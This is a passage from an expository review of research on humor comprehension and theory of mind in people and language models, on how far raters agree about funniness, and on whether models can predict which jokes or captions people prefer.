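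These results are weaker evidence that a missing theory of mind makes the other cartoons hard. Samson and Hegenloh's Asperger group mentioned irrelevant details more often with every type of cartoon, so a focus on detail may explain part of the difficulty. In *Seven decades after Hans Asperger's observations*, Samson, Huber and Ruch (2013) gave a standard humor test to 40 people with Asperger syndrome and 113 others. The groups did not differ significantly in how funny they found the jokes and cartoons, although the Asperger group described themselves as less cheerful and more serious. The researchers point out that a person may not laugh at a joke because of low motivation or a bad mood, as well as a lack of ability.

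Belief cartoons may also simply be harder to explain than physical ones. In *A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes* (Marjoram, Tansley and colleagues, 2005), 20 people with schizophrenia and 20 without were asked to explain 32 physical cartoons and 31 belief cartoons, which involved ignorance, false belief or deception. In one belief cartoon, a man thinks somebody is holding a gun to his back, but the object is a guitar. The people with schizophrenia explained 73% of the physical cartoons and 41% of the belief cartoons, while those without explained 88% and 73%.

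The drop was twice as large in the schizophrenia group (32 percentage points against 15), which could mean that people with schizophrenia have a specific problem with theory of mind. But the control group also found the belief cartoons harder, and Marjoram and colleagues concede that people with schizophrenia may do worse on any harder task. The scoring made the belief cartoons harder still by requiring explanations of them to use words about mental states.

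Aykan and Nalçacı (2018), in *Assessing Theory of Mind by Humor*, avoided the scoring problem by having people choose a cartoon's meaning from four options. Among 103 students, those with more autistic traits scored lower on the theory-of-mind cartoons (p = 0.034). This is modest evidence, and the category covered much more than false beliefs. Nine experts had sorted the cartoons by whether a viewer needed to understand people's "social relations, values, feelings, and thoughts".

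### Irony, hints and faux pas in language models

Psychologists have several story-based tests of theory of mind that a language model can take in the same form as a person. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five of them to 250 people and three models. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats. The table shows how the models compared with people.

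| Test | What the respondent has to work out | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Where someone will look for an object that moved while they were away | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Irony | Whether a speaker is being ironic | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | What an indirect remark is asking for | Better | Equal | Worse |
| Strange stories | Why a character says something misleading or not literally true | Better | Equal | Worse |
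| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | Worse | Much worse | Better |

These models date from 2023, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Four of the tests were already public, so Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for them with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items, so it was not just repeating memorized answers.

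The faux pas result was unusual. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her visiting friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The respondent is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. GPT-4 recognized that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Of 349 responses to such questions, only two stated that the speaker did know.

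### A failure to commit

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what Lisa knew. It might have identified both possibilities but been unable to tell which was more likely. Or it might have identified the more likely one but been too cautious to commit to it.

To find out, they asked whether Lisa *more likely* knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now answered every item correctly. This rules out the first two explanations, provided that GPT-4 wasn't choosing "didn't know" every time. That answer is always right in a test containing only faux pas, so a model could get a perfect score without reading the stories.

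To close this loophole, Strachan and colleagues ran a second experiment with six new stories, each in three versions. In the faux pas version, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know the crucial fact. In another version it suggested that the speaker did know, and in the neutral version it suggested neither. They gave the stories to the models and to 900 more people. GPT-4, like the people, shifted its answers to match the version. Of its 90 answers to the neutral version, 42 were unsure, compared with 6 of 90 for the faux pas version. LLaMA2 did not distinguish the neutral version from the one suggesting that the speaker knew. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

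GPT-4 could work out what Lisa knew and LLaMA2 couldn't, even though LLaMA2 scored higher on the original faux pas test. GPT-4's low score was an elicitation failure, and a small change of wording fixed it. Its original answer was also defensible, since the story never states what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues suspect that training against making things up had made the model cautious, but they did not test this.

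The same caution could lead a model to write a poor joke even when it has made the right inference. The new question required GPT-4 to pick the likelier explanation, but a joke writer has to commit to one without being told to. A story about Lisa's blunder isn't funny if the narrator adds that she may or may not have known about the curtains.

### Newer results

GPT-4's results also varied between studies. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, note that it scored about 67% on the hinting test in one earlier study and nearly 100% in Strachan's. They ran their own tests in November 2023, with prompts written to discourage vague answers. Two raters scored the free-text answers against the test manuals. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on a version of the faux pas test for adults, although it used words such as "maybe" in up to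 42% of its answers.

Models from 2025 do well on most of these older tests. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, multiple-choice questions covering 46 kinds of task. Scores on non-literal language mostly fell between 80% and 95%. On questions from older tests, average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%, which makes good models hard to tell apart.

The exception was perception, meaning what another person can see or sense from where they are. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the models were systematically choosing a tempting wrong answer. They had to answer immediately, so they might have done better with room to reason. This weakness could matter for humor, since the man at the wrong end of the guitar is mistaken only because he can't see behind him.

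All these tests use questions about characters in a story. Someone telling a joke is more like a player in a game, who has to anticipate what another person expects. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-4.1 averaged a payoff of 18.5, well below people's. When it was told to predict the employer's move first, its payoff rose to 27.8, about the same as people's. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, averaged 26.6 without that instruction. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of differing sophistication and did better than people.

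Better prediction can't fully explain the improvement from predicting first, although it looks like another case of a prompt bringing out a hidden ability. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models' payoffs also rose substantially. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

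### From a joke to a belief

Suppose a model writes a good joke in which a character acts on a false belief. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents beliefs. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The joke works only if the character has a false belief.
2. The model composed the joke, and did not copy it or fill in a familiar form.
3. Composing it required the model to keep track of what the character believes separately from what is true.
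4. Keeping track in this way is what it means to represent a belief.

The fourth premise depends partly on what "representing a belief" means. Someone who thinks it requires conscious understanding will reject the premise, whatever jokes the model writes. The argument is more useful as a claim about what the model can do.

The first premise can fail even for jokes that seem to be about beliefs. A viewer could laugh at the therapist cartoon only because the therapist is lazy, without considering what the patient thinks. Samson's participants show how easily this could happen.

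Most objections concern the second premise. A man who mistakes a harmless object for a gun is a familiar comic figure. Once a model has learned the form, it can replace the guitar with an umbrella or a cucumber and still have the man raise his hands. Whoever invented the form tracked the beliefs, much as the developers of the pun program JAPE supplied its understanding.

Testing with new items partly answers the objection. GPT-4 succeeded on Strachan's new stories without having memorized them, but they had the same logic as the old ones, so it could still have learned the form. Altered items, where a small change makes the familiar answer wrong, are a better test. For example, if the man turns round and sees the guitar, he has no reason to raise his hands, but a model that has learned only the form will probably have him raise them anyway.

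Models have often failed altered false-belief tests, for example when the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. But these failures are ambiguous. Strachan and colleagues gave such items to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many of the models' errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, such as what a transparent bag reveals, rather than a failure to represent beliefs. A tester should therefore first check that the model knows the character can see through the bag.

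The third premise faces a similar challenge. A model might have learned that the words "nobody told him" usually come before a blunder, and use this association without tracking what anyone believes. But simple associations work only in some situations, so this explanation becomes less plausible as the model gets the character's behavior right in a wider variety of new situations, including those where the familiar cue is misleading. One joke can't show that much variety, so the argument needs a set of jokes designed to provide it.

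### Jokes that differ only in the belief

The cartoon studies compared different cartoons, which varied in much more than whether they involved a belief. A better test would use pairs of jokes that are as alike as possible. Here is an example of such a pair:

- *The town has turned the parking lot into a duck pond, and nobody has told Grandpa. He recommends a space near the middle.*
- *The town has turned the parking lot into a duck pond, and nobody has updated the parking app. It recommends a space near the middle.*

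Both jokes depend on out-of-date information and have almost the same wording, but only the Grandpa joke requires the reader to think about what a person believes. If a model understands the app joke but not the Grandpa joke, and this happens across many pairs, it probably has trouble reasoning about beliefs. If it understands neither, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in recognizing that the parking spaces are now under water.

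The two sets must be equally hard for people, or the comparison will have the same flaw as the schizophrenia study. Researchers could test the pairs on people first and keep only the pairs in which people understand both items equally well. They should also score answers by content, without requiring words such as "believes". They should ask each question in more than one way, since GPT-4's results on faux pas changed greatly with the wording.

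A third version would test whether a model is relying on a learned joke form: *Grandpa watched the town turn the parking lot into a duck pond. He recommends a space near the middle.* Now Grandpa knows about the pond, so he is either joking or trying to get rid of the car. A model that still explains the line as an innocent mistake is responding to the form and not to what Grandpa knows. Strachan's three versions of each faux pas story work in much the same way, though the stories aren't jokes.

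The same material could test joke writing. A researcher would give a model only the first sentence, in which Grandpa either knows or doesn't, and have it write the second. Judges who didn't know which version the model had received would guess from the punchline whether Grandpa knew. If they were usually right, the model must have taken into account whether he knew when it wrote the joke, even if none of the punchlines was very funny.

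The researcher could test whether the model also considers its listener by having it tell the joke to someone who walks past the pond every day and to someone who has never visited the town. The first listener may need only Grandpa's advice, but the second also has to hear about the pond.

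## How far people agree about what is funny

Whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it, whereas a question about what a character in the joke knows has a right answer. Researchers therefore ask several people to rate each joke and usually average their scores. How useful that average is depends on rater agreement, which is the extent to which people judging the same items agree more than they would by chance.

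### Five measures of agreement

Suppose three people rate five jokes from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). The numbers are invented.

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Joke 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Joke 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Joke 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Joke 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Ann and Ben give the same score to three of the five jokes, or 60%. If we count scores of 2 and 3 as "funny" and the rest as "not funny", they agree on four jokes, or 80%. This measure doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two people who each called 90% of jokes unfunny at random would agree 82% of the time.

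Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when there are two raters. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Ann calls 60% of the jokes funny and Ben 40%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). They agree 80% of the time, so κ = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62.

Fleiss's kappa applies the same formula to three or more raters. The observed agreement is the share of all pairs of verdicts that match, which is 0.73. The chance agreement, calculated from the overall share of "funny" verdicts, is 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.44, which is lower than before because Cleo is stricter than the other two.

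In their basic form, both kappas treat every disagreement alike, so a 0 against a 3 counts no more than a 2 against a 3. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the disagreement into account:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same joke, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table. D_o is 0.80 and D_e is 2.48, so α = 0.68. An α of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

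The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the jokes. It has several versions. ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a random sample from a larger pool and describes a single rater:

ICC(2,1) = V_jokes / (V_jokes + V_raters + V_rest).

V_raters is the variance from some people being stricter than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance. In the table, the three variances are about 1.03, 0.17 and 0.23, which gives an ICC of 0.72. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k raters. It divides the last two variances by k, which here gives 0.89.

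The same fifteen ratings give agreement figures from 0.44 to 0.89, depending on the statistic, so a reported "agreement of 0.7" means very little unless we know which statistic was used.

### Why an average can be reliable when individuals disagree

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters when a single rater has reliability r:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. Each rating can be treated as the joke's general appeal plus that person's own deviation from it. At a reliability of 0.2, appeal accounts for 20 of every 100 units of variance and deviations for 80. When ten people's ratings are averaged, their deviations partly cancel and the 80 units shrink to 8, so appeal makes up 20 of the remaining 28 units.

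A reliability of 0.71 means that a second group of ten people from the same pool should produce average ratings that correlate with the first group's at about 0.71. Individuals still agree little with each other, since the ratings of any two people correlate at only 0.2, and a joke with a middling average may have bored half the group and delighted the rest.

The formula also assumes that people rate independently. Some online joke sites show how many votes a joke already has, and *Oogiri-Master* (2025) warns that this can bias later raters towards popular jokes. When it does, agreement rises because people copy each other.

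The same arithmetic gives the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach, given how much the raters disagree. Imagine a model that knows the general appeal of every joke exactly. Its predictions have a variance of 20 and the ten-person averages have a variance of 28. Their covariance is 20, because appeal is all they share. The correlation is therefore

20 / √(20 × 28) = √0.71 ≈ 0.85.

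The correlation between a model's predictions and the average rating from k people has a ceiling of √r_k, where r_k is the reliability of that average. For one person's ratings the ceiling is √0.2, or about 0.45, so a model that correlates with individual raters at 0.45 may already predict the jokes' general appeal perfectly.

This is a higher standard than human performance. By the same reasoning, one person's ratings would correlate at only about 0.38 with the average of ten other people. A model could therefore beat a typical person at predicting the average and still be far below the ceiling.

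### Agreement in real datasets

In *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (Hossain, Krumm and Gamon, 2019), people tried to make news headlines funny by replacing a single word, and five judges scored each of the 15,095 results. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) collected about 20 ratings for each of 10,000 tweets and short texts for a competition called HaHackathon. In *ExPUNations* (Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2022), five trained annotators rated each of 1,999 texts, nearly all of them puns. *AmbiPun* (2022) describes a program that writes puns, and three people rated the puns it wrote.

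| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | How funny a headline is | α = 0.20 |
| Meaney and colleagues | Whether a text is meant as a joke | α = 0.74 |
| Meaney and colleagues | How offensive it is | α = 0.52 |
| Meaney and colleagues | How funny it is | α = 0.12 |
| Sun and colleagues | How funny a text is | κ = 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Whether a machine-written pun works | κ = 0.49 |
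| *AmbiPun* | How funny a pun is | κ = 0.48 |

People agree well on whether something is a joke and poorly on how funny it is. The 0.49 for puns measures how well three crowd workers agreed on whether a sentence supported both meanings of the pun word, not on how funny it was. That is closer to a question of understanding.

The kappa of 0.41 measures agreement about funniness, but it compares each annotator with the majority, which presumably includes that annotator's own vote. This would make the figure too high. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.30. One of the better puns, about a drinker who needs "a leave of absinthe", got scores of 3, 4, 2, 1 and 2 out of 5.

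Although the HaHackathon figure is only 0.12, each text had 20 raters, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of about 0.74. A separate calculation supports this. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), which describes one team's entry, reports that the average scores of the humorous texts had a standard deviation of 0.56, or a variance of 0.31. The typical variance between people rating the same text was 1.79, which adds about 0.09 to the variance of a 20-person average. The remaining 0.22 reflects real differences between texts, which implies a reliability of about 0.71. Another 20 people would therefore rank the texts in a broadly similar order, even though two people rating the same text typically differed by nearly two points on a scale from 0 to 5.

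The competition also asked teams to predict which jokes would divide people, meaning those whose ratings had above-median variance. Five of the leading teams got exactly the score a program would get by calling every joke divisive, and the winner scored barely higher. The task was partly unfair because a variance estimated from 20 people's ratings is uncertain, so many jokes near the median must have been mislabeled.

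### A ceiling for the headline competition

*SemEval-2020 Task 7* (Hossain, Krumm and colleagues, 2020) describes another competition that used Hossain's headlines. Teams predicted each headline's average score on a scale from 0 to 3. The winner's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a miss, was 0.497, compared with 0.575 for a program that always guessed the overall average. The winner's mean squared error was thus 25% lower.

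With an alpha of 0.20 and five judges, the average ratings have a reliability of about 0.56. Even a model that perfectly predicted each headline's general appeal could therefore have removed only about 56% of the squared error. The winner's improvement looks small, but it was nearly half of what was possible.

In the other task, teams saw two edits of the same headline and picked the one with the higher average funniness rating. The winning team was right 67.4% of the time. If a headline's appeal and raters' personal deviations from it both follow a bell curve, a perfect predictor would have been right about 77% of the time. The true limit is probably lower, because two edits of the same headline tend to be closer in funniness than two random headlines.

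Judges can disagree much more about one edit of a headline than about another. One original headline reported that Amazon, Facebook and Google could save billions thanks to a tax bill. When "billions" was changed to "pennies", the average rating was 2.2 and the judges largely agreed (a standard deviation of 0.4). Changing it to "puppies" brought an average of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Hossain and colleagues note that the "puppies" version needed more judges.

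### How JEST chose its raters

In *JEST*, a 2026 benchmark for programs that rate jokes, Toplyn and Amir report an ICC(2,k) of 0.87, which seems to contradict everything above. The benchmark has 80 two-sentence texts. One is about pajamas designed to look like office wear, so that "you can get fired and go straight back to bed without changing". Seven people who had written jokes for American television scored each text from 0 to 3 for how funny they thought typical American adults would find it.

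The benchmark uses only three of the seven. Toplyn and Amir chose the three whose scores were spread most evenly over the four categories. The last row of the table is calculated from the first by inverting the Spearman-Brown formula.

| | All seven raters | The chosen three |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,k), for the average | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.50 | 0.72 |
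| Texts that all the raters scored identically | 20% | 41% |
| Implied reliability of one rater | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The average of the three raters is more reliable than the average of the seven because the three agree with each other unusually well. Averaging fewer raters normally lowers reliability, and three typical members of the panel would have an ICC(2,k) of about 0.66.

Toplyn and Amir chose the three raters for their generosity rather than their agreement, but the effect was much the same. Two of the seven raters were very strict, with average scores of 0.35 and 0.51, and a rater who gives nearly every joke a zero can't do much to separate good jokes from bad ones. Toplyn and Amir also preferred the more generous raters because the benchmark is meant for chatbots that react to a user's jokes.

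The choice still changes what the figure means. ICC(2,k) assumes that the raters are a random sample, which is what lets the result apply to other raters like them. These three are not a random sample, so 0.87 is a poor guide to the figure three other comedy writers would produce. The 0.82 for all seven is easier to defend. Toplyn and Amir also report that the two sets of averages rank the texts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, though part of that correlation is automatic because both sets include the three raters' scores.

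Agreement also depends on the choice of texts, because a wider range of quality raises it. Toplyn and Amir wanted a quarter of the texts in each category, so they had ChatGPT write about a quarter of them as ordinary remarks with no joke, and then hand-picked the final 80. If personal deviations have a variance of 0.8 and the jokes' appeal has a variance of 0.2, the reliability is 0.2. If adding some non-jokes raises the variance in appeal to 0.8, the reliability rises to 0.5, although people agree no better about the real jokes.

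To screen their judges, Hossain and colleagues edited 20 headlines by hand, making some funny and some not. On these headlines, alpha was 0.57 among colleagues in their research group and 0.64 among the crowd workers who passed the screening. On the real headlines, it fell to 0.20. The 0.64 was somewhat circular, since workers passed by giving those same 20 headlines scores close to the colleagues' scores.

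### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement arises because individual raters are inconsistent. A person who gives a joke 3 may give it 2 after hearing forty more. Measuring this inconsistency requires having people rate the same joke twice, but the headline and HaHackathon data include only one rating per person per text.

Repeat ratings would help separate personal taste from noise. Suppose two people's ratings correlate at 0.2, but one person's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.6. Then 20% of the variance is appeal that everyone shares, another 40% is stable personal taste, and the last 40% is noise. The noise ceiling would depend on what the model predicts. A model that predicts the same rating for everyone could reach a correlation of √0.2, or about 0.45, with individual ratings, but one that fully accounted for each person's taste could reach √0.6, or about 0.77.

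People may rate a joke low because they lack the knowledge to understand it or because it isn't to their taste. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023), a review of how researchers evaluate machine-written humor, gives the example of a joke in which Trump changes a lightbulb because "he was told Obama installed it". Someone who doesn't know that Trump reversed many of Obama's policies will miss the point, while a Trump supporter may see it and not be amused, and both might score the joke 1.

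HaHackathon let raters answer "I don't get it" to separate jokes they didn't understand from jokes they didn't find funny. But the organizers counted that answer as a zero in the average rating, so the average doesn't distinguish the two. A joke that half the raters found very funny and the other half didn't understand would get a middling score.

*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed these answers by age and gender. On a set of traditional jokes, women chose "I don't get it" in 7.4% of their ratings and men in 5.8%. Women may have understood the jokes less often, or they may only have been more willing to admit it when they didn't.

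People rated jokes slightly less funny when they found them offensive. Funniness correlated at −0.13 with how offensive people thought a joke was in general and at −0.19 with how much it offended them personally. For men, general off纪ensiveness made almost no difference. The effect could be larger on particular jokes. In one, the speaker claims to help "blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women rated it 1.3 for funniness and 2.2 for offensiveness on average, while men rated it 2.0 and 0.17. But this joke is not typical, because Meaney and colleagues took it from the 40 on which men and women differed most about offence.

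Over the whole dataset, the differences between groups were tiny. When Meaney and colleagues compared the average male and female ratings of each text, the men's average was higher for 53% of texts, compared with the 50% expected if gender made no difference. With over 120,000 ratings, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but it is far too small to explain why two people so rarely agree.

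Culture can matter more. Across five studies, *Beyond Laughter* (2026) found that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to create and appreciate humor with a deeper meaning. Pooling the two groups would make this difference look like noise. But culture can't explain HaHackathon's low agreement either, since all the raters were native English speakers from the United States.

Researchers can also group people by their ratings. *Who Laughs with Whom?* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026) did this for *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players write funny answers to a prompt. The study sorted 276 active users of an oogiri website into seven clusters, based on the 57,751 votes they had cast for answers, and estimated which features each cluster favored. Most clusters liked wordplay, but one liked self-deprecating answers and another disliked them. The correlation between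 two clusters' preferences ranged from −0.39 to 0.41.

These clusters are weak evidence for distinct types of humor taste. The method divides people into however many groups the researcher requests, whether or not real groups exist. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 for well-separated clusters, was 0.025. Murakami and colleagues also estimated the clusters' preferences from the same votes they had used to form the clusters, so some differences were bound to appear. A stronger test would be to form the clusters using half the prompts and compare their preferences on the other half.

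Even so, averaging all users' preferences can hide a model's agreement with some of them. Murakami and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose the funniest answers to the same prompts. Its preferences correlated at −0.22 with those of all users together but at 0.57 with those of one cluster of users. A researcher who saw only the overall correlation would conclude that the model's taste was unlike people's.

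### Scores or comparisons

Cleo's scores in the first table are lower than Ann's and Ben's, but the three never contradict each other about which of two jokes is better. At most, one of them rates two jokes equally when another prefers one. Much of their disagreement is about how to assign scores. The JEST raters had the same problem on a larger scale, with average scores from 0.35 to 1.74.

Pairwise comparison, in which raters judge which of two jokes is funnier, avoids this because a strict rater and a generous one can both prefer the pennies to the puppies. It also avoids having to combine scores from groups who used a scale differently, a problem that Hossain and colleagues suspect affected some extra training data in their competition.

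To turn many such judgments into a ranking, researchers often use a Bradley-Terry rating, a strength score fitted to pairwise results so that rating differences give win probabilities. If jokes i and j have ratings θ_i and θ_j, the probability that a rater prefers i is

P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)).

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two jokes' ratings. If joke A beats joke B 75% of the time, A's rating is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If B also beats joke C 75% of the time, A is about 2.2 above C and should beat it 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Raters therefore don't need to compare all 3,160 possible pairs in a set of 80 jokes.

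Pairwise comparisons can also rate things other than jokes. Murakami and colleagues rated features such as wordplay or length by counting a win for each feature found only in the preferred answer over each feature found only in the other. A 2026 joke-writing competition, covered later, ranked models using ratings from pairwise votes.

Comparing jokes in pairs shows only which one is funnier, so the winner may still be a bad joke, and the resulting ratings could look the same whether all the jokes were brilliant or all were dreadful. If two jokes are equally funny, forcing a choice between them adds only noise.

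Bradley-Terry also assumes that a single ranking fits everyone. Suppose a third of the audience ranks three jokes, from most to least funny, as pun, satire, slapstick. Another third ranks them satire, slapstick, pun, and the rest rank them slapstick, pun, satire. Two-thirds of the audience then prefer the pun to the satire, two-thirds prefer the satire to the slapstick, and two-thirds prefer the slapstick to the pun. The fitted ratings would all be equal and would predict an even chance for every pair, just as they would if nobody had any preferences. Using comparisons instead of scores corrects for some raters being stricter than others, but not for differences in taste.

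### What a study should report

Loakman and colleagues examined 17 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which people evaluated machine-written humor, irony or sarcasm. Only nine reported any measure of agreement among raters. Seven gave some information about the raters, but none gave their age or gender. Only four described any training for raters. The review recommends an "evaluation statement" that covers the number of raters, how the researchers recruited and paid them, their background and first language, the definitions and examples they received, and how far they agreed.

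The question raters are asked also matters. The headline judges and the JEST writers predicted what a large audience would enjoy, while HaHackathon's raters said how funny they themselves found each text. People might agree more about the public's taste than about their own, so agreement figures from the two kinds of question are not directly comparable.

Researchers should report the agreement between individual raters separately from the reliability of their average, and name the statistic used for each. They should also report whether raters could see each other's votes and how the study treated people who didn't understand a joke. If the researchers dropped any raters or added any obvious non-jokes, they should report agreement with and without them. Anyone who scores a model against the ratings should also estimate the noise ceiling, because a correlation of 0.4 can be excellent or poor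 depending on how high that ceiling is.

Individual ratings are the most useful thing to publish, because other researchers can calculate everything else from them. Toplyn and Amir offer the scores of all seven writers to researchers who ask, so anyone who disagrees with their choice of three can choose differently.

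## Whether models can predict what people find funny

Researchers can test how well a model predicts what people find funny without having it write jokes. They show it jokes that people have voted on and check whether it prefers the ones people preferred. A model that does well could also judge new jokes. Later sections cover programs that use such judges to pick the best of many jokes or to train a model to be funnier. If the judge predicts people's preferences badly, both methods will favor the wrong jokes.

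### Picking the funniest card

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete the sentence on a black card with a phrase from a white card, usually a rude or absurd one. An online version shows a single player one black card and ten white cards, and the player picks the funniest. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) gave 4,947 of these rounds to five models between January and March 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model saw every round twice, with the white cards in a different random order each time.

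The five language models chose the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for random guessing. Claude did best, and DeepSeek and GPT did worst. A program that picked the white card with the best record in other rounds scored 19.11%, higher than all five models, although it did not use the black card and so had no information about the joke the two cards would make. Another program, trained on more detailed features of the cards, scored 19.77%.

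That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The program had learned from 84,110 other rounds which cards these players like, while the models saw no examples of players' choices. The prompt also asked for "the single funniest white card" rather than the card the player picked. Someone who hates toilet humor may still know that other people will love it. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses a prompt for the New Yorker caption contest that asks for the caption "that you think humans found funnier". Running the card test with both wordings would show whether the models have unusual taste or are bad at predicting other people's. The models also had to answer immediately, so they might do better with room to reason.

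### What the models have in common

Depending on the pair, two models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, which was more often than any model agreed with the players. Fettach and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the agreement between models to two biases.

One is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. DeepSeek picked the third card too often, Grok the tenth, and Claude the early ones. The order was random, so no position should have won much more than 10% of the time. When the order changed, the models made the same choice in only 50% to 63% of rounds, although some of that inconsistency comes from randomness in how they generate text.

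However, position bias can't explain why different models agree. Fettach and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one model's choice in the first ordering with another model's choice in the second. Two models that always picked the third card would usually have picked different phrases, so position bias lowers the measured agreement.

Topic bias is a better explanation. The four models other than GPT picked more cards about bodies and bodily fluids than the players did (31% to 40% of their choices, against 21%) and more cards about sex (29% to 38%, against 24%). GPT picked fewer cards about sex than the players did (15%). All five models picked fewer cards than the players about politics and society (6% to 8%, against 14%) and about race, gender and other kinds of identity (3% to 5%, against 10%). Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models avoid some subjects,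 but they didn't test this.

To measure how much these habits affected the choices, they built a simple statistical model that used only the topic and position of each white card, not the black card. It predicted 36% of Grok's choices and 17% of GPT's. People also have favorite cards, as the popularity program shows, but Grok's choices seem to depend less on the particular joke than people's do.

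### How well anyone could have done

It is unclear how poor a score of 18% is, because the noise ceiling for this task is unknown. Only one player chose in each round, so the data can't show how often two players would agree.

Suppose two players choosing from the same ten cards would pick the same one in 20% of rounds. This could happen if each round had five equally popular cards and five that nobody ever picked. The best possible predictor would then be right 20% of the time, and a model that scored 18% would be close to that limit. But players would also agree 20% of the time if one card appealed to 40% of them and the other nine to about 7% each. The best possible score would then be 40%, and 18% would be poor.

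The program that scored 19.77% shows that the ceiling is at least about 20%, so all five models fell somewhat short of it, though how far short is unknown. The finding that models agree more with each other than with people is also hard to interpret, because people may agree with each other just as rarely as models agree with them. Showing a few hundred of the rounds to twenty players each would settle both questions.

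A model with a low average could also match some players closely, as GPT-5.1 did in Murakami and colleagues' study of the Japanese game oogiri. Fettach and colleagues compared groups by gender, politics, race and other characteristics and found no large differences, though with 824 identified players they could have missed small ones. Unlike Murakami and colleagues, they did not group players by taste.

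### Tuning a model to one audience

The New Yorker caption contest is a better test of whether a model can predict what an audience finds funny, because many people rate the captions. They rate each one as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and the website ranks the week's captions, often more than 6,000. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models compare a caption from the top ten with one ranked 1000–1009. In a harder version, the captions came from ranks 30–39 and 300–309. The models read a description of each cartoon instead of seeing it.

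Zhou and colleagues first tried to improve the model's understanding. Nearly a quarter of the machine-written descriptions contained mistakes. One described a snake swallowing a calf-like animal as a turtle. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of the captions by OpenAI's o1-preview raised it to 76%, whereas GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%.

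They then tried to tell the models about the audience with nine "persona" prompts, in which the model was to imagine being, for example, a white female lawyer in her fifties who grew up in New York reading the magazine. That persona was the best for GPT-4o, but it raised accuracy only from 73.5% to 76.5%. Each figure comes from 200 pairs of captions, so the three-point difference could easily be chance. A different persona raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy from 47% to 61%, but Gemini scored just 51.8% on the full test with its best persona. All the personas lowered o3-mini's accuracy.

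Finally, they trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, using the crowd's ranking as the right answer, and tested it on 100 other cartoons. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The prompted version used the best persona, five worked examples and o1-preview's explanations.

| | Top 10 against ranks 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3 | 53.9 |
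| GPT-4o, tuned, without explanations | 79.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o, tuned, with explanations | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Five experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0 | 66.0 |
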